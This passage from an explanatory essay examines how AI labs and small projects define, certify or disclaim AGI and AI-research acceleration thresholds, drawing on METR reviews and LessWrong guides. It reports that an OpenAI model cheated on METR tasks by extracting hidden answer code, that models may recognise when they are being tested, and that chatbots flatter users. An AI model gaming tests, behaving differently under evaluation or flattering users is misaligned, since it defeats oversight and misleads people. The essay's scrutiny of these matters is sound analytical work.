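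The levels also differ in kind, so a system need not reach them in order. In 2026 OpenAI announced new mathematical results from its models, which looks like Level 4, while Astra failed to complete most of the office workflows in AutomationBench, which looks like an incomplete Level 3. It was also unclear where AGI belonged on the scale. Fortune (2024) left open whether it was Level 4 or a further level OpenAI had not listed, while The Decoder matched the Charter's definition to Level 5. An employee who heard that Level 2 was close therefore couldn't tell how far away AGI was.

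In June 2025 Wired reported on "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", a draft paper by OpenAI researchers, dated September 2024, that the company had not released. According to Wired, a Level 1 system in the draft uses language fluently and does a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner. A Level 2 system does harder tasks, including some that would take a trained expert an hour. The draft placed many of OpenAI's models at Level 1 and some near Level 2. It gave no single definition of AGI, on the grounds that the term was too vague and too binary.

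These levels were more precise than the ones OpenAI had shown its staff, because they referred to hours of an expert's time, which people can measure. Wired's unnamed sources saw a danger in that precision, because the paper could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI and thereby reduce Microsoft's rights. Microsoft's lawyers could have quoted OpenAI's own researchers, who had put the company's models near the bottom of a five-step scale and called AGI too vague to define.

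OpenAI denied that it had held the ideas back to protect the partnership, and described the five levels as an early attempt at terminology rather than a scientific paper. It did publish the draft's central idea a few months later, which supports the denial. In a March 2025 post quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI wrote that it now viewed the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". But that statement doesn't commit OpenAI to anything, whereas a published rating of its own models would have given Microsoft something to cite. The public evidence doesn't establish why the paper remained unpublished.

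### How Anthropic compares Claude with its own researchers

In safety documents, companies use capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger extra precautions) much as they use the word AGI in speeches, to mark the point at which they should start to behave differently. The thresholds for AI R&D come closest to AGI. A system that could do the work of AI researchers might design its own successor, which might then design a better one. This process is called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI published two long pieces about it on one day in September 2026, and Willison (2026) commented, "I think it's their new AGI".

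In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained two thresholds for AI R&D. A model crossed the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The higher one required AI progress to run at about twice its 2018–2024 average pace. Anthropic still used both ideas in July 2026, when it reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. These conditions are much more precise than the Charter's because they specify whom the model has to match and how much progress has to speed up.

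The evidence used to apply these criteria has been less impressive than their wording. In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Eleven people chose it immediately. Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the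 question directly.

METR found several faults with Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. The result would have looked the same whether all 16 had privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%, and only the second would justify calling the risk very low. Anthropic told employees in the survey's title and opening lines that it would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct only overestimates of risk. METR also objected to the inference itself, because progress might speed up enormously without full automation if AI systems carried out all the experiments while people chose the research direction.

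METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. It based this on its own tests and on several months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a field of research. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi similarly concluded in February that the release decision was right but the process behind it was breaking down.

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic reported on both conditions again in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. It wrote that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers", and that internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". Five days earlier, the company had announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its model R&D. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* explains that the company uses "leads"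 to mean that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The two statements are compatible, because a person still chooses the task and answers for the result, but they give very different impressions when read separately.

Anthropic added that external testing was consistent with its finding, but this evidence is weaker than it may sound. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and asked whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's R&D, or would do so now. It said its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Anthropic could also review and edit the text before METR approved it.

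### Six weeks after the Opus 5.5 card

METR published a much deeper investigation of Anthropic on 5 November. Its researchers had spent eleven weeks with internal data and staff, and had seen results for unreleased models. They compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that figure very uncertain.

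Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the findings with Anthropic's policy and wrote that it seemed to her that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed", in a post reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This is less clear if only the part of the acceleration due to AI counts. The pace rose by 0.9 times its old level, and attributing 80% of that rise to AI gives 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old level. The same calculation gives about 1.4 and 2.4 at the ends of the confidence interval, and the threshold of 2 lies well inside that range.

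METR warned that progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Even with a numerical criterion, competent people can disagree, in this case about which baseline to use, how to isolate the effect of AI and how long "sustained" is.

Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up had been rising. According to thezvi, the company put it at 1.5 times or more in the Opus 5.5 card, and Infobae gives 1.7 for the later card on Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. System cards are limited as a measure of research speed across the whole company, because each card covers one released model and the most recent evidence comes from unreleased ones.

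The staff surveys now pointed the other way. In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR called these answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and a gain in one person's productivity doesn't translate into an equal gain for the company. Suppose that half the time an advance takes is staff work and the other half is waiting for experiments. If the staff work goes 12 times faster and the waiting stays the same, the total time falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, and research goes only about 1.8 times as fast. A 12-fold gain in individual productivity is therefore consistent with METR's estimate for the company, but neither that figure nor February's "unlikely" is a good measure of whether the threshold has been crossed.

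Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to censor non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. "We redacted a lot", Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He explained that an account of what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. That is a respectable reason, but Anthropic could give the same one if the evidence were embarrassing. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy.

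### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that, "according to our measurements", it had met an internal goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by September. Such an intern works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

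OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour, and that the median researcher spent more than $600 a day on the agents at customer prices. These figures show that researchers used the agents heavily, but not whether the agents' work was good. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

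The success rates are more relevant. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks from researchers, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

That evidence fits the definition only loosely. Eight hours is one working day, but the definition mentions a few days. The definition also doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed, so an agent that managed one three-day task in ten could qualify. Frequent help from a person is consistent with "under human direction", though, and a supervisor would expect to give an intern some help. OpenAI could defend the claim, but the company set the goal, wrote the definition, made the measurements and announced the result.

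OpenAI plans to take a similar approach with the researcher. The Decoder reports that in autumn 2025 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said they would "define what that means" when the time came, rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. The goal therefore has a date but no fixed test, which makes it easier to meet.

Still, OpenAI included the intervention rate in the post, called its methods preliminary and warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its metrics. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that in an essay published at the same time, Pachocki described growing dangers and called on AI companies to slow down.

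In June, METR (2026), an outside evaluator, addressed a related question by trying to estimate the "50% time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model older than Astra. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how one counts cheating attempts.

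| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | In working days of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11 hours | 1.4 |
| Leave it out | about 71 hours | 9 |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | more than 33 |

The first row implies that Sol would fail more than half of the tasks that take a few days, while the other two imply that it would complete most of them. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied. From these it concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D and did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

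That threshold is far above an intern. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for months. METR's judgement therefore neither supports nor contradicts the later claim about the intern. Anthropic regards a doubling of the pace as dramatic, while OpenAI's corresponding figure is five, so a laboratory could meet Anthropic's threshold while being less than halfway to OpenAI's.

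METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR understood that the staff were checking only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### What companies tell investors

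Company filings show what companies tell investors about AGI, which can be compared with what their executives say on stage. The investment firm The Motley Fool searched American securities filings from January 2023 to 14 October 2026 for five terms: "artificial general intelligence", "AGI", "superintelligence", "superintelligent" and "artificial superintelligence". It counted a term only where a company was discussing its own risks, products, strategy, spending, investments or contracts. Caporal reports in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* that 29 companies had used such language, 21 of them for the first time after June 2025.

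The number is weak evidence of how seriously companies take AGI. Twenty of the 29 used the terms only in press releases filed with the regulator or in securities offering documents. Of the 515 companies in the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 share indexes, 437 mentioned AI in their 2026 annual reports, but only Meta used any of the five terms. Even in Meta's report, the term Caporal describes is "superintelligence", which the company defines as AI that surpasses human intelligence. Meta told investors that it was hard to predict when superintelligence might arrive and that it was investing now. Amazon and the chipmaker AMD each filed a press release containing OpenAI's standard description of its mission. Microsoft's mention was the most substantial because it concerned the company's rights to OpenAI's models after AGI.

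Nvidia is the clearest case of a company whose filings don't repeat its public claims about AGI. Huang announced that AGI had arrived, yet none of Nvidia's 15 annual and quarterly reports since 2023 mentions it. The company's only use of the term in a filing is a quotation from the chairman of SoftBank, a Japanese investor. Huang wrote his post on 6 September, after Nvidia had reported on the quarter that ended in July. The next quarterly report was not yet due when the search ended, so the omission shouldn't be read as a retraction. But he had made a similar declaration earlier in the year, which Nvidia evidently saw no need to report to investors.

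A search for five terms also misses companies that describe the same thing in other words. One example is Anthropic's prospectus, which the company made public in late October, too late for the index. In the passages reporters have quoted, Anthropic writes about "highly advanced models" and recursive self-improvement. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes a warning that models which help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes another warning, that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". These warnings are closer to Anthropic's AI R&D threshold than to any definition of AGI.

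The prospectus also affects how far the threshold can be trusted. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that, in a version Reuters reviewed before publication, Anthropic admitted that models may recognise when it is testing them and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model that behaves differently in tests could seem less capable than it is. Lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk, so a single sentence is limited evidence, but Anthropic has little to gain from inventing a weakness in its own tests.

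### Whether to trust the internal criteria more

One can argue that the internal criteria are more trustworthy because they have consequences for the company. Brockman lost nothing by saying "we're there", but when OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, it had to restrict a product it wanted to sell, so it had good reason to make sure the rating was right. One can also argue that the internal criteria deserve suspicion, because the company decides a rating that may restrict its own product, and outsiders see only the evidence it chooses to show. Shakeel Hashim called this "a private company grading its own homework" in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), where he was writing about safeguards that British government testers could not check in their final form.

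Both arguments start from the burden a yes places on a company, and together they imply that its yes and its no deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose that a company which has crossed a burdensome threshold admits it half the time, and that a company which hasn't crossed it says so by mistake only 1% of the time. A declaration then multiplies the odds that the company has crossed the threshold by 50, while a denial only about halves them. The numbers are invented, but the asymmetry holds whenever companies are reluctant to announce bad news and hardly ever invent it. On this reasoning, OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra is strong evidence, and Anthropic's repeated finding that its models are below the AI R&D threshold is fairly weak evidence until someone else confirms it. When a claim brings praise and no burden, a yes deserves more skepticism. This applies to the research intern, even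 though OpenAI tracks it internally.

The consequences for Anthropic of declaring that a model has crossed a threshold are uncertain. In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, the company reserved the right to change the contents at any time, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the whole arrangement rests on trust. Anthropic used that right within months. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI R&D among the changes to the policy. An update can make a threshold stricter, clearer or looser, but a developer that changes a threshold while its models approach it should expect people to ask why.

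Anthropic's investors, meanwhile, may welcome the doubling of pace that the threshold is meant to catch. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", so that Claude improves Claude, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The doubling would then be both progress on the business plan and a warning under the safety policy. This conflict of interest gives outsiders a reason to want the underlying numbers, though it doesn't show that any particular finding is false.

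Aguilera Briones leaves corporate safety levels out of his ratings of AGI definitions because companies impose them "by fiat" and don't offer them as descriptions of intelligence. He would audit only who writes, certifies and revises them. That is too lenient on one point. Whether AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic is a question of fact, and one can ask, as with any definition of AGI, whether competent judges would agree on the answer. METR's investigation came closest to such a test. People outside Anthropic saw the evidence and reached a less reassuring conclusion than the September card, which is better than relying on the company's word alone, but everyone else now has to trust METR instead.

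A threshold also matters less if the company makes the important decisions without it. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January, and move dozens of employees to security, monitoring and safeguards. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, he called this a precaution and said that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. The delay is more expensive than a fuller risk report, and he did not attribute it to a threshold.

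## How project documents assert or rule out the claim

METR needed eleven weeks and the cooperation of Anthropic's staff to examine how fast the company's research was speeding up. Small companies and lone developers rarely get such scrutiny, so readers usually have only what a project has written about itself. Some of these projects announce an AGI, and others state that they don't claim to have one. A handful of examples can't show how common either statement is, and many of the examples are pages self-published without independent review.

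### Three announcements

Genesis is a personal assistant program that runs continuously on its user's machine. In the program's README, *Genesis*, its developer WingedGuardian announces that "Personal AGI is here" and describes Genesis as an architecture that "makes the AGI claim explicitly". By personal AGI, WingedGuardian means a system that remembers everything, learns from every interaction, thinks while its user sleeps, earns autonomy by showing competence, and improves every day. As support for the claim, WingedGuardian offers 150,000 lines of open-source code that anyone may read, run and challenge.

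A few lines after the announcement, WingedGuardian says that Genesis isn't really AGI, because "true" AGI would need what Genesis does to be part of the language model itself, which WingedGuardian can't change. WingedGuardian suggests that "proto-AGI" or "pseudo-AGI" might be a better name, but the README still ends with "AGI is here."

Genesis relies on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its reasoning, and adds memory, a schedule and rules about when to act. One can make a claim about the combined system, but much of what it does well may be due to Claude. WingedGuardian's main promise, which is about the additions, is that after six months Genesis should be a fundamentally different system because of what it has learned from its user.

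An outsider could test that by running two copies on the same Claude model, one with six months of memories and one with none, giving both the same new tasks, and having someone grade the results without knowing which copy produced them. The model has to be the same because Anthropic also improves Claude in the meantime. WingedGuardian instead reports that the number of stored memories grew from 1,188 at the end of March 2026 to 30,320 in early June. That shows the program stores a lot, but not that it works better as a result. The README also says that by day 180 Genesis will be "evolving its own architecture", yet further down it lists changes to the program's own code under version 5, and the current version is 3.

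In the undated blog post *I Have Built a Working AGI*, the entrepreneur Nova Spivack describes a secret system called Magenta-1. He grants that nobody can define an objective criterion for AGI and bases his claim on "what I am observing". He writes that the system out-thinks him on subjects he knows well, and that it is self-aware and self-improving in much the way a highly educated analyst is. He considers its ability to learn from itself the real signature of AGI.

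Outsiders can't check any of this, and two details in the post count against the claim. Magenta-1's objectives are limited for now to research and analysis, which is a narrow basis for claiming generality. Spivack also approves every change to the system's code, which is a sensible precaution but means that some of the "self-improvement" may be his. He writes that the system studies industries and financial markets, so he could have published dated forecasts by the system and by himself for others to score later, without revealing how it works. Good forecasts from the system would support the claim that it out-thinks him on markets, but not that it is an AGI.

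Integral AI, a company founded by two former Google employees, announced "the world's first AGI-capable model" in a press release in December 2025. It gave three criteria:

- the system teaches itself entirely new skills in unfamiliar domains, without existing datasets or human help;
- it learns without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects;
- learning a skill takes no more energy than a person would use to learn it.

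The first is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence. The third is unusual. It could be checked with an electricity meter, but the result depends on what one counts. A person uses about 100 watts, so LeCun's 17-year-old needs about 2 kilowatt-hours for her 20 hours of driving practice. An AI chip that draws 700 watts uses that much in under three hours. If her first 17 years count too, her total is about 15,000 kilowatt-hours, but then the machine's total must include all its earlier training.

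Integral AI published no energy figure in the release. It reports that robots learned new skills in real environments without supervision, but doesn't name the skills, give success rates or mention an outside tester. "AGI-capable" could mean that the model is an AGI or that it might become one. The company's chief executive calls the model "still in its infancy".

| | Genesis | Magenta-1 | Integral AI's model |
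|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Remembers, learns, acts unprompted, improves daily | Self-aware and self-improving | Learns new skills alone, safely and with little energy |
| Evidence | Source code, counts of memories | The developer's impressions | Robot trials without figures |
| Certifier | The developer, who invites users to disagree | The developer | The company |
| What outsiders can check | The code and a running copy | Nothing | No results, though they could test the criteria if they had access |

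### Why code and private demonstrations are weak evidence

The number of lines in a program is weak evidence of what it can do. Programmers can often shorten a program considerably without changing what it does, and a very long program may still do a single narrow job. General and non-general programs are about equally likely to have 150,000 lines, so by Bayes' theorem that number should hardly change anyone's mind about whether a program is general.

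Publishing the code is still useful, because other people can run their own tests and see whether the parts the developer describes exist. Genesis, for example, rates each procedure it has learned by this formula:

confidence = (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2)

A procedure enters the top tier after at least eight successes, if its confidence is 85% or more. Eight successes without a failure give a confidence of 9 ÷ 10, or 90%, but a single failure lowers it to 9 ÷ 11, or 82%, which is too low. A reader can verify that the program follows this rule. But Genesis itself classifies the outcomes, so a procedure could reach the top tier because the program classifies poor results as successes.

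The main problem with a private demonstration is selection. The developer chooses the tasks, usually from fields the system was built for, and nobody else learns how many attempts failed. Developers can also misjudge how much their own prompts and corrections contributed. A demonstration would be better evidence if a stranger chose the tasks on the day and published every result.

### Projects that rule the claim out

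Mian Zhang / Ouroboros is a small project that studies how AI agents learn from failure and when they should be allowed to act. On its web page *Claim Boundaries*, under the heading "No AGI claim", the project states that it doesn't claim general intelligence, consciousness or human-like wisdom. It also doesn't claim to lead any benchmark ranking, to make money from live trading, to have approved any system for deployment, to build autonomous weapons or to replace qualified professionals.

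Mian Zhang / Ouroboros' *Canonical Claim Boundary* states what each of five positive claims does not prove. One claim is that the project's test, WisdomBench, measures learning from failure over time and not just success at a single attempt. The project says this does not prove human-like wisdom, reliability across all agents or safety in deployment.

The project also specifies how to attack its claims. A critic can present a counterexample to a formula, show that test answers leaked into the data, find a stronger baseline (a simpler method that does as well), or show that the published commands don't reproduce the result. The critic has to cite a fixed version of a public file and give the smallest example that shows the fault. If the objection is valid, the project promises to repair the claim, narrow it or mark it as blocked.

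This is far more than Spivack or Integral AI offer, but the project decides which objections are valid. Some of its claims also can't be refuted by evidence, although the list suggests they can. One is that a high-risk action by an AI system "should not earn action credit" until certain records exist. People can disagree with that recommendation, but no dataset could show it to be false. The claim about WisdomBench is the easiest of the five to test, although the name suggests a measure of human wisdom, which the project says it isn't claiming to provide.

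### How a claims policy works

A claims policy governs a whole class of statements, whereas a non-claim rules out only one. Thales, a French defence and technology group, publishes a claims policy for AGILAB, its software for running AI experiments and recording how each result came about. AGILAB's *Evidence Claims Policy* covers what READMEs, release notes, demos and badges may say about evidence and legal compliance. It does not concern general intelligence, despite the product's name.

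The policy lists the allowed claims and the support each one needs. For instance, writers may say that AGILAB "records reproducibility evidence" only if the software has written a file that describes the run or its outputs. A second list pairs phrases to avoid with replacements.

| Avoid | Use instead | What the change removes |
|---|---|---|
| "EU AI Act compliant" | "designed toward auditability and reproducible engineering evidence" | A legal verdict |
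| "certified" | "supported by local tests, release proof, or published artifacts" | An outside certifier who doesn't exist |
| "tamper-proof" | "tamper-evident", if a supplied program recomputes the hashes | The idea that nobody could alter a file |
| "full audit trail" | "bounded evidence trail for the documented AGILAB workflow" | The idea that the record covers everything |

(A hash is a short code computed from a file. If someone changes the file, the code no longer matches, so others can detect the change but not prevent it.)

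The policy also defines codes that checking programs should return. AGI_VERIFY_ARTIFACT_HASH_FAILED means that a file no longer matches its hash, and AGI_VERIFY_UNSUPPORTED_CLAIM means that "a public claim is broader than the evidence can support". A program can easily detect the mismatch, but it would probably struggle to detect the unsupported claim, because the checks the policy lists compare files, hashes and release details and don't involve reading prose. A program could search for the forbidden phrases, but it would miss other wording, such as "meets every European requirement", so a person probably has to make that judgement.

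The last rule requires anyone who adds a claim to update the policy in the same change as the software or file that supports the claim. If a feature is only planned, the text must describe it as planned, and the claim must stay out of badges and release evidence. Such a rule would have barred WingedGuardian from listing Genesis's future changes to its own code among the things Genesis does by day 180.

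### Rewriting "our agent is an AGI"

The same method works for claims about general intelligence. For example, a company might have an office agent called Clerk, built on another company's language model. An outside office manager writes 120 tasks for it, 30 of each of four kinds, and grades the results. Clerk completes 78, or 65%. The company starts with the sentence it would like to write, "our agent is an AGI", and replaces every word it can't support.

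1. *Our agent is an AGI.* This needs a definition and a test that matches it. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues covers ten domains, including hearing and long-term memory, and the company tested neither. It can only write about the kind of work it tested.
2. *Our agent can do office work.* Office work also includes calming an angry customer and noticing that a colleague has forgotten a deadline. The test covered only invoices, scheduling, letters and research questions.
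3. *Our agent can process invoices, schedule meetings, write letters and answer research questions.* Clerk succeeded at 90% of the invoice tasks but only 20% of the research questions, and "can" hides the difference. The company needs to give the numbers.
4. *Our agent completed 27 of 30 invoice tasks, 24 of 30 scheduling tasks, 21 of 30 letters and 6 of 30 research questions.* "Our agent" doesn't identify a version, and "completed" leaves open who judged the work and whether anyone helped.
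5. *Clerk 2.1, running on the model named below, completed 27 of 30 invoice tasks, 24 of 30 scheduling tasks, 21 of 30 letters and 6 of 30 research questions without human help. An office manager who doesn't work for us wrote and graded the tasks, which we publish here with all the results.*

Evidence now supports each word in the last version, provided the company publishes the files. The sentence could still mislead if the company ran the test ten times and reported the best run, so it should also state the number of runs. The company's policy would list "AGI" as a phrase to avoid. It would also list "human-level", because no person did the same tasks for comparison. When version 2.2 comes out, the company has to repeat the test before it changes the number in the sentence.

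The method removes the word AGI only because the company has no evidence for it. If someone at the company objects that the new sentence no longer expresses what they believe, they can still write "we are trying to build an AGI", which needs no test as long as it is true and nobody presents it as a result. They could also keep the word in a claim about Clerk if they supplied all six parts of the claim, from the exact system to the consequence.

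### What LessWrong asks of people with a breakthrough

After long conversations with a chatbot, some people come to believe that they have built an AGI, awakened a conscious one or made some other major discovery. Many of them post about it on LessWrong, a forum where many readers work on AI. In 2025, LessWrong users wrote two widely read guides for people in this situation.

*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025) explains why a chatbot's praise is poor evidence. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and the models become very good at inferring what a particular user wants to hear. A user who writes like a researcher on the verge of a discovery gets admiring replies. According to the guide, this enthusiasm is "totally uncorrelated with the actual quality of your ideas". If so, a chatbot is as likely to praise a bad idea as a good one, and its praise is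 no evidence that an idea is good.

The second guide, by eggsyntax (2025), *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, lists warning signs, such as a chat of more than eight turns, no earlier peer-reviewed work in the field, and words like "recursive", "quantum" and "emergent". It then asks the reader to do three things:

1. Give a description of the project to a different leading model, from a new account or with memory switched off, without saying whose work it is. Decide beforehand how much weight to put on the answer.
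2. State a specific hypothesis that makes a numerical prediction, register the prediction publicly, and run an experiment that would show the hypothesis to be false if it is.
3. Write the shortest and clearest account possible, with links to the data and the model's assessment, and ask politely for feedback.

The two guides disagree about the first step. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* calls a chatbot's value judgements "pretty much fake" and warns that asking for brutal honesty only makes it negative about everything. Eggsyntax thinks a fresh model with a neutral prompt can do better. In the comments, Eggsyntax reports having tried several models on such cases and planning to drop Google's Gemini from the recommendations because it flattered too readily. One could settle the matter by testing whether a model given the prompt can tell sound projects from unsound ones.

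A commenter on eggsyntax's post objects that the second step sets too narrow a standard for science, because scientists also make observations without a hypothesis and find better explanations for existing results. The commenter would instead ask whether the author knows the state of the field and has worked to make the idea useful to others. The objection is fair for theories, but it matters less for someone who claims to have built an AGI, because they have a system that they or others can test.

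Another commenter recognised their own project in the warning signs and felt "crushed and humiliated", but half-persuaded themselves that the signs didn't apply and kept working. When experts didn't answer their messages, the commenter decided to prepare a paper for peer review, where someone would have to evaluate it. The commenter accepts the warning but thinks it will also discourage some people with sensible ideas.

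LessWrong's moderators reject many such posts. In August 2025, they rejected Deckard (2025), *Why Scaling Creates "Out-of-Nowhere" Jumps*, saying that it relied heavily on a language model and seemed likely to come from an "LLM sycophancy trap". An untitled draft by Lumiaho (2025) was automatically rejected because detection software put the chance that a language model had written it above 50%. The rejection notice compares a first post to a college application, which should show that the writer can think clearly without AI.

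Such a rejection is a judgement on the writing, not the claim, and eggsyntax also warns against dismissing an idea just because a language model was involved. Under the *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, established users had to vouch for everything they posted and spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, from 2026, the moderators extended automatic rejection to established users and required them to label text that a model had written or substantially edited. They argue that readers treat a post as testimony. Saying that a chatbot wrote a statement does not explain why the author is so confident of it. A project whose README came from a chatbot has the same problem, because its AGI claim may have no certifier.

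Other sites have had similar trouble. SocArXiv, which hosts social science papers before peer review, turned away most papers on AI for about three months from November 2025. Cohen (2026), its director, says the pause was meant to relieve the moderators and give them time to write a policy.

### Whether a non-claim informs anyone

According to *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, many chatbot-assisted manifestos already contain disclaimers about how they differ from the rest, and readers have learned to ignore them. A statement of what a project does not claim is easy to write. An author can use it to show readers where the evidence ends, or to have something to point to when a critic objects.

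One way to tell the difference is to take the non-claim literally and cross out everything in the document that conflicts with it. *Manifesto on Artificial General Intelligence*, another post that LessWrong rejected, opens by saying it "does not assert a final truth", but then says that thinking in AI systems is "already observable" and that people who deny it are defending themselves psychologically. Almost all of that part would be crossed out, so the disclaimer protects the author without informing readers. The "No AGI claim" entry does much better, because the rest of the project's two pages is about narrower things and would lose little apart from the name WisdomBench.

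WingedGuardian frankly admits that Genesis isn't "true" AGI and explains why, which informs anyone who reads that far. But taken literally, the admission contradicts the announcement at the top, the last line and the "AGI" in the repository's name. Someone who sees only those parts will think Genesis is true AGI.

A non-claim can also pass this test and be useless because nobody would have believed the thing it denies, as with "This calculator is not an AGI." A non-claim should change what some reader expects or does. The Mian Zhang project states that its protocols are not deployment approvals, so an engineer who reads this knows that she needs an independent review before she puts them in a robot. AGILAB could use a similar non-claim, because a newcomer might well take the name to mean that Thales is building an AGI. The policy has ten entries on phrases to avoid, but none addresses this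 misreading.

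## Why projects forbid themselves the claim

A project that forbids itself to call its system an AGI gives up publicity and perhaps investment. One scientific reason to do so is that the term implies more than any test result shows. AI researchers made similar complaints about their own vocabulary long before anyone spoke of AGI.

### Names that assume the result

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott placed his own field "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". He made fun of several bad habits of AI researchers and admitted that he had them too. One was using "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes parts of a program will do.

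*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes McDermott's main examples, the names UNDERSTAND and GOAL. McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is begging the question and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He suggested that the researcher call it G0034 instead, and then see whether he can convince anyone that it carries out some part of understanding.

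Suppose a program turns the sentence "The dog chased the cat" into the record CHASE(dog, cat). If the procedure is called UNDERSTAND, a reader may assume the program knows that the cat was running too. If it is called G0034, she sees only that it puts three words in a fixed order, and she will ask what else it can do. (CHASE is also a wishful name, since nothing in the program represents what chasing is.)

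A few years earlier, in *Why Conniving is Better than Planning*, McDermott and Gerald Sussman had criticised the programming language PLANNER for misleading its users with basic commands that had "powerful names whose power is only superficial". In a summary also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Ireson-Paine describes another habit from the 1976 paper, in which a researcher lists the faults of version I of his program and then behaves as if he had already written version II. The Genesis README comes close to this when it describes what the program will do by day 180.

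"AGI" can be a wishful name for a whole system, and Mitchell finds that tests can have wishful names too. When machines beat the human scores on benchmarks such as the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset, headlines said computers were getting better than humans at reading, although the benchmarks tested only a narrow version of that skill. The name ARC-AGI could lead readers to make the same mistake about Astra's near-perfect score.

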